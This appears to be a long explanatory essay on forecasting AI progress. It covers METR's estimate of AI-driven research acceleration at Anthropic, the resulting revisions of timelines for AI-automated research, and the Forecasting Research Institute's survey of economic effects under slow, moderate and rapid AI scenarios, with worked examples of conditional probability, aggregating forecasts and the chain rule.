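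Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

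The estimate of 1.9 has its own weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls to about 1.5. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

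Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

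METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Forecasters outside the company could therefore have reasoned well in August and still underestimated it.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up of at least that size by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the fastest of the group's.

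In August, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. SAR is the more advanced milestone, so his median for it can't have been earlier. His SAR median therefore moved by at least two years in under three months.

The group reached its new dates by several methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
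| Extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

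The first four don't allow for AI speeding up research further as it improves, which could make them too slow. But staff may exaggerate in their reports, and several of the methods depend on data from one company.

In the last method, the group kept its existing model and discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. This removed more than 96% of the runs in the fastest author's version of the model. The remaining runs combine several unusual input values. Nobody had much reason to check that the model behaved sensibly in those cases, and the model had just failed to predict the acceleration. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the growth in most runs that reach 1.7.

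The February date is a conditional forecast, with METR's estimate as its baseline. To turn it into an overall probability, a reader needs the chance that AI really has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In an example with invented numbers, SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is real and a 25% chance if it isn't. A reader who is 90% sure of the speed-up would then put the overall chance at 80% × 90% + 25% × 10% = 74.5%, and one who is 60% sure would put it at 58%. If the reader's confidence in the speed-up is below about 45%, the overall chance is below 50%.

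Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong, but they describe that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Others had also expected less acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own views. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the documentation for a model released six weeks earlier, so part of the news was public before METR's report.

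### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts like these rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares them with data on AI's performance in actual research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The time horizons he estimates from capability scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

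Part of that gap comes from the 80% success threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI therefore probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person hours, perhaps ten times the length at the 80% threshold. Which threshold matters depends on how the company uses AI. A human researcher who can easily check the output may accept a 50% success rate, but an AI researcher that works without supervision needs to be far more reliable.

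A gap in level also closes quickly if growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. Naam's more important point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the real milestones will arrive much later than the benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI's figures show substantial progress over a longer period. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models. As AI improves, researchers may also give it harder tasks of the same length, which would make its progress look slower than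 it is.

Naam and METR could both be right. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, whereas Naam looked at how well AI performs in ordinary research at two other companies. A company could double its rate of progress on benchmarks while its AI still failed at most of the long, unsupervised projects that SAR would have to handle. Naam's data on real research are more relevant to a forecast of SAR, though they cover only a few months.

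Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The only such cause that METR ruled out with confidence was faster growth in training compute. If AI accounts for half of the acceleration rather than 80%, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.45 instead of 1.7. The difference matters for takeoff speed because AI's contribution could grow as AI improves, whereas a company can't increase its spending at the same pace forever.

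METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a forecast that starts from this measurement begins with 15 months of uncertainty.

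### How wide a baseline distribution should be

The forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, so the latest dates may not be right, and a reader can't predict which way the next revision will go. The revisions show how much the forecasters can learn within a few months, and so how wide their distributions should have been.

In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. His later medians for AC all fall within that range. Someone who had used the whole distribution, rather than only "2032", would have been prepared for the 2026 revisions. Even so, if SAR arrives in February 2027, as the filtered runs suggest, he will have given less than a 10% chance to AC arriving so early.

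In August, the three authors' median dates for AC spanned 26 months, although the authors shared a model and much of the same evidence. A distribution based on one author's settings leaves out that disagreement. A reader with no reason to prefer one author can preserve it by averaging their probabilities for each date. Averaging the three median dates would hide the disagreement by giving a single date near the beginning of 2029.

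A forecaster who predicts many things should expect a few surprises, so Kokotajlo's figure of less than 4% is a less clear failure than it looks. If ten independent predictions each have a 4% chance of being exceeded, the chance that at least one will be is 34%. But this surprise is more serious because the whole forecast depends on the speed-up from AI.

A forecaster can widen the distribution by including model error from the beginning. Suppose the model gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance. The forecaster thinks the model has a 75% chance of being about right, and that the speed-up has a 30% chance if the model is wrong. The overall chance of the speed-up is then 75% × 4% + 25% × 30% = 10.5%. If the speed-up occurs, the chance that the model is about right drops to 3 / 10.5, or 29%. A forecaster who had never considered that the model might be wrong would have to keep using it,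 as the filtered forecast does.

Forecasts of takeoff speed need a wider margin of error than forecasts of dates. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and that he expected little evidence about takeoff within a year. In August, the group made very fast takeoffs less likely by accounting for the time it takes to train a new AI with each software improvement. The November forecasts instead suggest a faster takeoff. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. Its abilities include AI research, so it presumably can't come before SAR. Each forecast therefore implies at least a 35% chance that, if SAR arrives before 2028, TED-AI does too.

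That figure isn't comparable with Lifland's 30% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year, because the milestones differ. A reader who needs P(B) for a takeoff of under a year has no long series of forecasts to rely on, but could try a low value and a high one. If an event is 50% likely in a fast takeoff and 10% likely otherwise, a 20% chance of a fast takeoff gives an overall probability of 18%, and a 70% chance gives 38%. Reporting that range would be more honest than using the P(B) from the latest update.

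## Surveys that ask for forecasts at each speed, and how the answers are recombined

A reader who takes P(B) from one forecaster and P(S | B) from another can't be sure that both had the same baseline in mind. A survey can avoid this by asking every respondent for both numbers and an overall forecast. Readers can then use the law of total probability to weight the conditional forecasts by the probabilities of the baselines, and compare the result with the same people's overall forecast.

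In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the American economy at each speed of AI progress. Most of the team work at universities or at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average.

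Of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey, and some of those didn't meet the criteria for the sample. The team also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of the 69 economists come from that group.

### Three levels of progress by 2030

The survey describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. AI has an ability, for this purpose, if it is as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than they do. These are some of the abilities in each description:

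| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but people make almost all breakthroughs | Runs laboratories with human assistants and quickly improves things like solar cells | Finishes years of research in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance programming | Handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Handles almost all jobs of up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
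| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

These descriptions aren't takeoff speeds in the sense used so far, because they have no starting milestone. AI could fit the rapid description after five years of steady progress or after a one-year takeoff that begins in 2029. A takeoff that begins in 2031 would fall under slow or moderate progress, however short it was. The survey's forecasts for 2050 are also conditional on AI's level in 2030, so a forecast for 2050 under "slow progress" has to include futures in which AI takes off during the 2030s.

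Here are the average probabilities that each group gave to the three scenarios, with the two AI groups combined as "AI experts":

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Forecasts vary much more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability below about 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

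The respondents then forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6% at the start of 2025. These are the economists' median forecasts:

| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
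| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect slower growth than the average of about 4% a year in the United States from 1951 to 1973. In their written explanations, they often mention that companies take decades to make full use of a new technology. They also cite shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

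The economists are far from certain about what would happen in the rapid scenario. Their 80% intervals for 2050 are 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

The participation forecasts also depend on how the team weighted the answers. Senior and North American economists were less likely to take part in the survey, so the team gave more weight to the answers of those who did. This lowered the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%, a change nearly as large as the 3.3-point gap between the overall forecast and the one for rapid progress.

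Karger and colleagues also estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. They subtract forecast participation under rapid progress (55.0%) from that under slow progress (59.2%) and apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million adults, which gives roughly 11 million. This assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario. They acknowledge that futures with rapid and slow progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

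### Do the conditional forecasts add up to the overall ones?

For the economists, they nearly do. Weighting their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by their average scenario probabilities gives

38.6% × 2.0 + 47.4% × 2.6 + 14.0% × 3.3 = 2.47,

which rounds to the 2.5% that they gave as their overall forecast. The same sum works less well for the AI experts:

| | Economists, recombined | Economists, stated | AI experts, recombined | AI experts, stated |
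| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Participation, 2030 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Participation, 2050 | 57.6% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |

The AI experts may each be coherent about growth in the 2040s even though their median forecasts for each speed don't recombine into their median overall forecast. This can happen for two reasons.

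One concerns how a single person answers. Suppose a forecaster is sure that growth will be 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The weighted average is 20% × 10% + 80% × 2% = 3.6%. But the forecaster's median is 2%, because growth has an 80% chance of being exactly that. The law of total probability applies to probabilities, and a similar rule applies to averages, but no such rule applies to medians, which are what the survey asked for.

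The other reason is that the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the next. In this made-up example, three forecasters all expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and each calculates an overall average correctly:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Ben | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
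| Chloe | 60% | 3% | 2.6% |

Their median overall forecast is 2.8%. Their average probability of rapid progress is 30%, and their median growth forecasts are 8% with rapid progress and 2% without it. Recombining these published figures gives 30% × 8% + 70% × 2% = 3.8%, which is one percentage point too high. Nobody made a mistake; the gap arises because the person who thinks rapid progress is most likely also expects the least growth from it.

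The near-perfect match for the economists is therefore only weak evidence that they are coherent, since errors in different directions could cancel out and produce the same match. A proper test requires checking each person's answers separately.

Karger and colleagues ran several such tests. One checks that the overall median is no higher than the highest of the three conditional medians and no lower than the lowest. This must hold because, if growth has at least a 50% chance of exceeding 2% in every scenario, it has at least that chance overall. The team pointed out failures to the experts and superforecasters and let them revise their answers, then dropped the forecasts that still failed. For growth up to 2030, this left 66 of the 69 economists. Members of the public could not revise their answers, and only 295 of the 401 remained, so about a quarter of them had failed a very lenient test.

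Another test compares a person's overall forecast with the weighted average of their conditional forecasts, but it excludes very few responses. According to the published formula, it flags a response only if the gap is more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall could have a gap of 12.5 percentage points without being flagged. For a participation rate of 61%, the gap would have to exceed 305 points, which is impossible for a percentage. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the test can flag an incoherent participation forecast only if the overall figure is below about 17%, less than a third of the current rate.

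The answers about uncertainty allow a stricter check. For some questions, respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles both overall and for rapid progress, and the team fitted a probability distribution to each set. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and the standard deviation of their growth forecast is 3 points under rapid progress but only 2 points overall. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so rapid progress alone contributes at least 50% × 9 = 4.5 to the overall variance. The overall forecast has a variance of only 4, so these answers are inconsistent whatever the person forecasts for the other scenarios.

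Between 6% and 16% of the economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question, according to the study's detailed table, though its main text gives a range of 11% to 21%. Of the public's distributions, 22% to 42% failed. Some of these failures may come from the shape of the fitted curves rather than from people's beliefs.

### Do people disagree about speed or about its effects?

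Two economists who disagree about future growth may disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how AI will affect the economy at a given speed. An earlier analysis by Cunningham concluded that most disagreement was about how fast AI will advance, but Karger and colleagues conclude that most of it is about AI's economic effects at a given speed.

They pool all the economists' distributions into one and divide its variance into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the shares are:

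- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

Disagreement about effects is thus about 50 times as large as disagreement about speed. The gap is even wider for participation in 2050, at 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for speed.

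The economists' quartiles help explain these numbers. The quartiles for the probability of rapid progress are 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress adds only about one percentage point of growth, so this 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. But the quartiles for growth given rapid progress are 2.9% and 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that rapid progress would make only a modest difference to growth. The study also gives an example with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of roughly 2% otherwise. Here, disagreement about speed accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3%. Many takeoff scenarios are closer to this example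 than to the economists' forecasts, because an outcome such as a decisive lead for one company may be likely at one speed and very unlikely at another.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economic effects may be disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Two people can forecast growth under "rapid progress" while imagining different AI abilities, and the calculation counts any resulting gap as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

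The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. The quartiles for the probability of slow progress are 43 percentage points apart, but the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so the effect on overall growth is about 0.26 points.

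The team capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to limit the influence of extreme forecasts. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median growth forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress. These experts expect the speed of AI progress to matter enormously, and the cap hides part of the effect they expect. It also hides some of their disagreement with the other respondents about AI's effects, so it isn't obvious which conclusion the cap favours.

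A second survey gives some support to the main finding. In February 2026, the institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers surveys about AI every month. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but the median overall forecast for growth up to 2030 was again 2.5%. If rapid progress raises growth by one percentage point, making it ten percentage points more likely should add only 0.1 points to the overall forecast. The probability may be higher because economists changed their minds between the two surveys or because the respondents were different. Both surveys ended months before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, so neither probability is a good guide to P(B) now.

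### "Best matches" is not the same as "happens"

The 14% for rapid progress is the probability respondents gave that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would most often choose "rapid" as the scenario that best matched the world. The panel has to choose one of the three scenarios, even if none of them is accurate. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the best match would be "slow progress", even though AI might never do everything that scenario describes.

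LEAP had used the same scenarios in 2025 but asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each one in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

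The same beliefs can produce very different answers. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is 30%. The expected share is 30% × 90% + 70% × 10% = 34%. But someone who reports the most likely share would answer 10%. Nobody knows which of these numbers the LEAP respondents had in mind.

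Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity. Murphy agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching", but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. In 2030, people may still disagree about how much progress AI has made, so there may be no objective fact to score forecasts against. The panel's verdict will be known, however, so the institute can reward people for predicting it accurately.

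That explains why the survey asks about a panel, but a vote share is still not a probability. The institute later reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same correction to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

Respondents in the economic study are asked for a probability, which solves the problem of vote shares, but some of the wording that caused the dispute has returned. The institute writes at one point in its summary that economists give a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing", and Karger and colleagues write of a 14% probability of it "occurring". Both use the more careful phrase elsewhere.

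Bouchard also thinks the slow scenario describes far too much progress. Because it is the lowest of the three options, people may treat it as the minimum they should expect. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the instructions allow for progress below the slow scenario and that other questions in the survey would have revealed a strong bias. He considered most of the abilities in the slow description close to what AI could already do in 2025. Murphy added that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level.

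Small differences in wording can matter. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. Neither side can show how much the three descriptions influenced the answers unless the institute gives another group a different set, for example one in which AI stagnates. The economic study may also have influenced respondents by telling them the averages from LEAP, which were 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid progress. The economists' 47% for moderate progress is very close to the figure they had seen, though their other two answers are not.

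Asking for the best match makes the forecasts much easier to recombine, because the three options cover every possible future without overlapping and their probabilities add up to 100%. If the survey had asked for the chance that each description would come true in full, most of the probability might have fallen outside all three, where there would be no growth forecast to use.

If respondents assign probabilities to whichever scenario comes closest, their conditional forecasts have to cover the same broad categories. Suppose a respondent gives a 4% chance to a future that fits the whole rapid description and a 10% chance to futures that only come closest to it, and expects growth of 5% in the first case and 3% in the second. The right forecast for the combined 14% is (4 × 5 + 10 × 3) / 14, or about 3.6%. If the respondent imagines only the full description when forecasting growth, the answer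 will be 5%, and anyone who multiplies that by 14% will overstate the rapid scenario's contribution to expected growth.

### Forecasts that depend on test results

A baseline assumption can also be a test result. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast, and how that probability would change if AI did well on various tests of its research ability.

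The survey measured progress by effective compute. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together when both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that such a test would settle most of this disagreement.

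The numbers also limit how likely the superforecasters could have thought success on the projects was. For a single coherent person, the joint probability of success and a threefold acceleration can't exceed the 8% overall probability of the acceleration, so the probability of success can be at most 8 / 18, or 44%. For the experts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 98%, which rules out very little. The experts may have expected AI to succeed, or may have thought that success would be only weak evidence of acceleration. Medians from 8 or 10 people can only suggest these limits, for the reasons given earlier.

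A shorter test was much less informative. Respondents assumed that AI would beat human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this by 2027, so assuming it barely changed their forecasts. If someone gives a result a 95% chance, learning that it has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1 / 0.95, which would raise a 20% probability to about 21%.

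The pilot found a much larger disagreement about what a threefold acceleration would do to society. It asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was over 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because both groups raised their estimates in similar proportions. If both tripled, for example, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%.

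As in the economic study, people who assume the same speed still disagree about its effects. Their written answers suggest that they may have been assuming somewhat different things, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on this. METR considers the results only suggestive because the sample was small and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

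### Combining answers from different people

When a survey collects P(B) and P(S | B) from many people, the combined estimate of P(S) can depend on whether the analyst multiplies or averages first. Suppose S can happen only if B does. One forecaster gives B a 90% chance and S a 90% chance given B, and another gives 10% for both. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers and then averaging the products gives S a 41% chance, while averaging the answers first and then multiplying gives 25%.

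If the analyst first calculates each person's joint probability, the results are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the analyst first averages the answers to each question, P(B) and P(S | B) are both 50%, and their product is 25%.

Averaging the joint probabilities keeps each forecaster's two answers together and gives each pair a 50% chance of being the right one to use. Multiplying the averages gives equal weight to all four ways of pairing the answers, which have joint probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. This method assumes that someone who is right about B is no more likely than anyone else to be right about S given B.

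The methods all use an average P(B) of 50% but differ in how they combine the forecasts of P(S | B). If B turns out to be true, an analyst who began by trusting both forecasters equally should now trust the one who gave B 90% nine times as much as the one who gave it 10%. Their forecasts then get weights of 90% and 10%, so the combined P(S | B) is 90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%. Multiplying this by 50% gives 41% again. Karger and colleagues use this rule in their pooled distributions, so the higher the probability a person gives to rapid progress, the more their forecast for the rapid-progress scenario counts.

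Whether to keep each person's answers together or multiply the averages depends on why the answers are correlated. Someone may expect both a fast takeoff and a loss of control because they think AI will soon do research without human help. Evidence of a fast takeoff would then also support their forecast of a loss of control, so the analyst should keep the answers together. Another person may give high probabilities to almost everything. Being right about takeoff would then be little reason to trust their other answer, and multiplying the averages would be safer. If chip specialists forecast the speed and diplomats forecast the politics, there are no pairs to keep together, and the analyst has to assume that errors in the two forecasts are independent.

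In the economic study, giving more weight to people who thought rapid progress more likely modestly raises the economists' conditional growth forecast and lowers the public's. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected 4.0% growth under it in the late 2040s, while the rest expected 3.3%. Among the public, the corresponding figures were 4.0% and 5.0%. As a rough illustration, if the first half of the economists gave rapid progress a 20% probability and the second half gave it 6.7%, the weighted forecast would be about 3.8%, compared with a simple average of 3.65%.

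The method of combining forecasts also affects how uncertain a group appears. For their main results, Karger and colleagues take the medians of everyone's 10th and 90th percentiles. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, this gives the economists a range of 1.2% to 5.5%. Pooling the individual distributions gives 1.2% to 6.4%, because a pooled distribution also includes the disagreement between people. Research they cite suggests that taking medians may produce more accurate forecasts, and that pooling well-calibrated forecasts worsens calibration. But taking medians leaves out the minority who expect very high growth. For 2050, the top of the economists' range is 7.0% with medians and 8.4% with pooling.

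## Judging a scenario step by step

The economy could reach any given growth rate in the late 2040s in many ways, but a scenario such as *AI 2027* comes true only if dozens of events all happen. One way to estimate its probability is to estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones, then multiply. Forecasters who have tried this for advanced AI have reached very different answers, and they disagree about whether the method itself makes the answers too low.

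### The chain rule

The chain rule says that the joint probability of a story is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given all the earlier ones. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Take a story in which an alarming AI accident leads to talks between Washington and Beijing, and the talks lead to a treaty. Suppose the accident has a 50% chance, talks have a 60% chance if the accident happens, and a treaty has a 40% chance if both happen. The whole story then has a 50% × 60% × 40% = 12% chance.

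Using the overall probabilities of the later steps would make the estimate too low, because they leave out how much each step raises the chance of the next. If talks have a 10% chance without an accident, their overall probability is 35%. If talks without an accident lead to a treaty 20% of the time, and there is never a treaty without talks, the overall probability of a treaty is 13%. Multiplying 50%, 35% and 13% gives about 2%, a sixth of the right answer.

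The first step in the chain can be a takeoff speed. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff when rating a story starts at the second step and leaves out P(A), the probability of a fast takeoff.

The result is very sensitive to the individual estimates. Ten steps at 80% each give a scenario an 11% chance, while ten at 90% give it 35%, and few people can tell whether an unprecedented event is 80% or 90% likely. Random errors partly cancel out, so if each of ten estimates is off by about 10% of its value in a random direction, the product is typically off by about a third. But if all ten are 10% too low, the product is too low by a factor of almost three.

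### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the chain rule to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which they define roughly as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. These are their ten steps:

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
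| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
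| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The two forecasters anticipated the complaint that they had multiplied unconditional probabilities. They say each number assumes success at all the earlier steps, and that without this assumption they would have put the probability of the growth in chip production far below 46%. Their 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace, and they expect that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay.

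"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" invites critics to substitute their own probabilities for each step, and argues that they would need unreasonably high ones to get an overall probability above 10%. If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79%. The paper's own estimates are equivalent to ten steps at 58%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the step, but it isn't an extreme probability.

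One critic, who debated the paper with Sanders online, objected to the framework more than to the numbers. Several steps can make up for one another. More computing power can compensate for weaker algorithms, and a very capable AI might do physical work with today's robots, while a weaker one would need much better machines. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five quantities is above average as if each of the five had to be above its own average. For five independent, symmetrical quantities, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance for their sum is 50%.

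Sanders replied that the paper uses conditional probabilities, but the critic is right that this doesn't help. With careful conditioning, the 3% would be accurate but would still answer the wrong question. Sanders has a better reply on robots. Many people around the world would happily operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them to, which suggests that robot bodies are a bottleneck even with human intelligence in control.

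One argument in another online discussion involving Sanders was that the last five probabilities should be much closer to 100%. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening before 2043, then in the rare futures where they do happen, they will probably finish just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to derail progress. Sanders had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same timing, because if AGI is due just before the deadline, even a short delay would make it miss 2043.

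Who is right depends on what the first five numbers mean. If they are the chances of the steps happening by 2043 in a world that may have wars, then multiplying by the chance of avoiding a disruptive war counts the risk of war twice. If they are the chances in a world without disruptions, the last five steps belong in the product. The paper's estimate is low either way, since removing the last five steps raises it only to 1.1%.

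The estimate is also three years old. But even if developers already had the algorithms and the fast learning, the other eight steps would still multiply to only 1.7%. The 16% for running costs matters most. It relies partly on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. The critic found that estimate the least convincing part of the paper. It implies that matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone has used, yet AI already matches people on many visual tasks.

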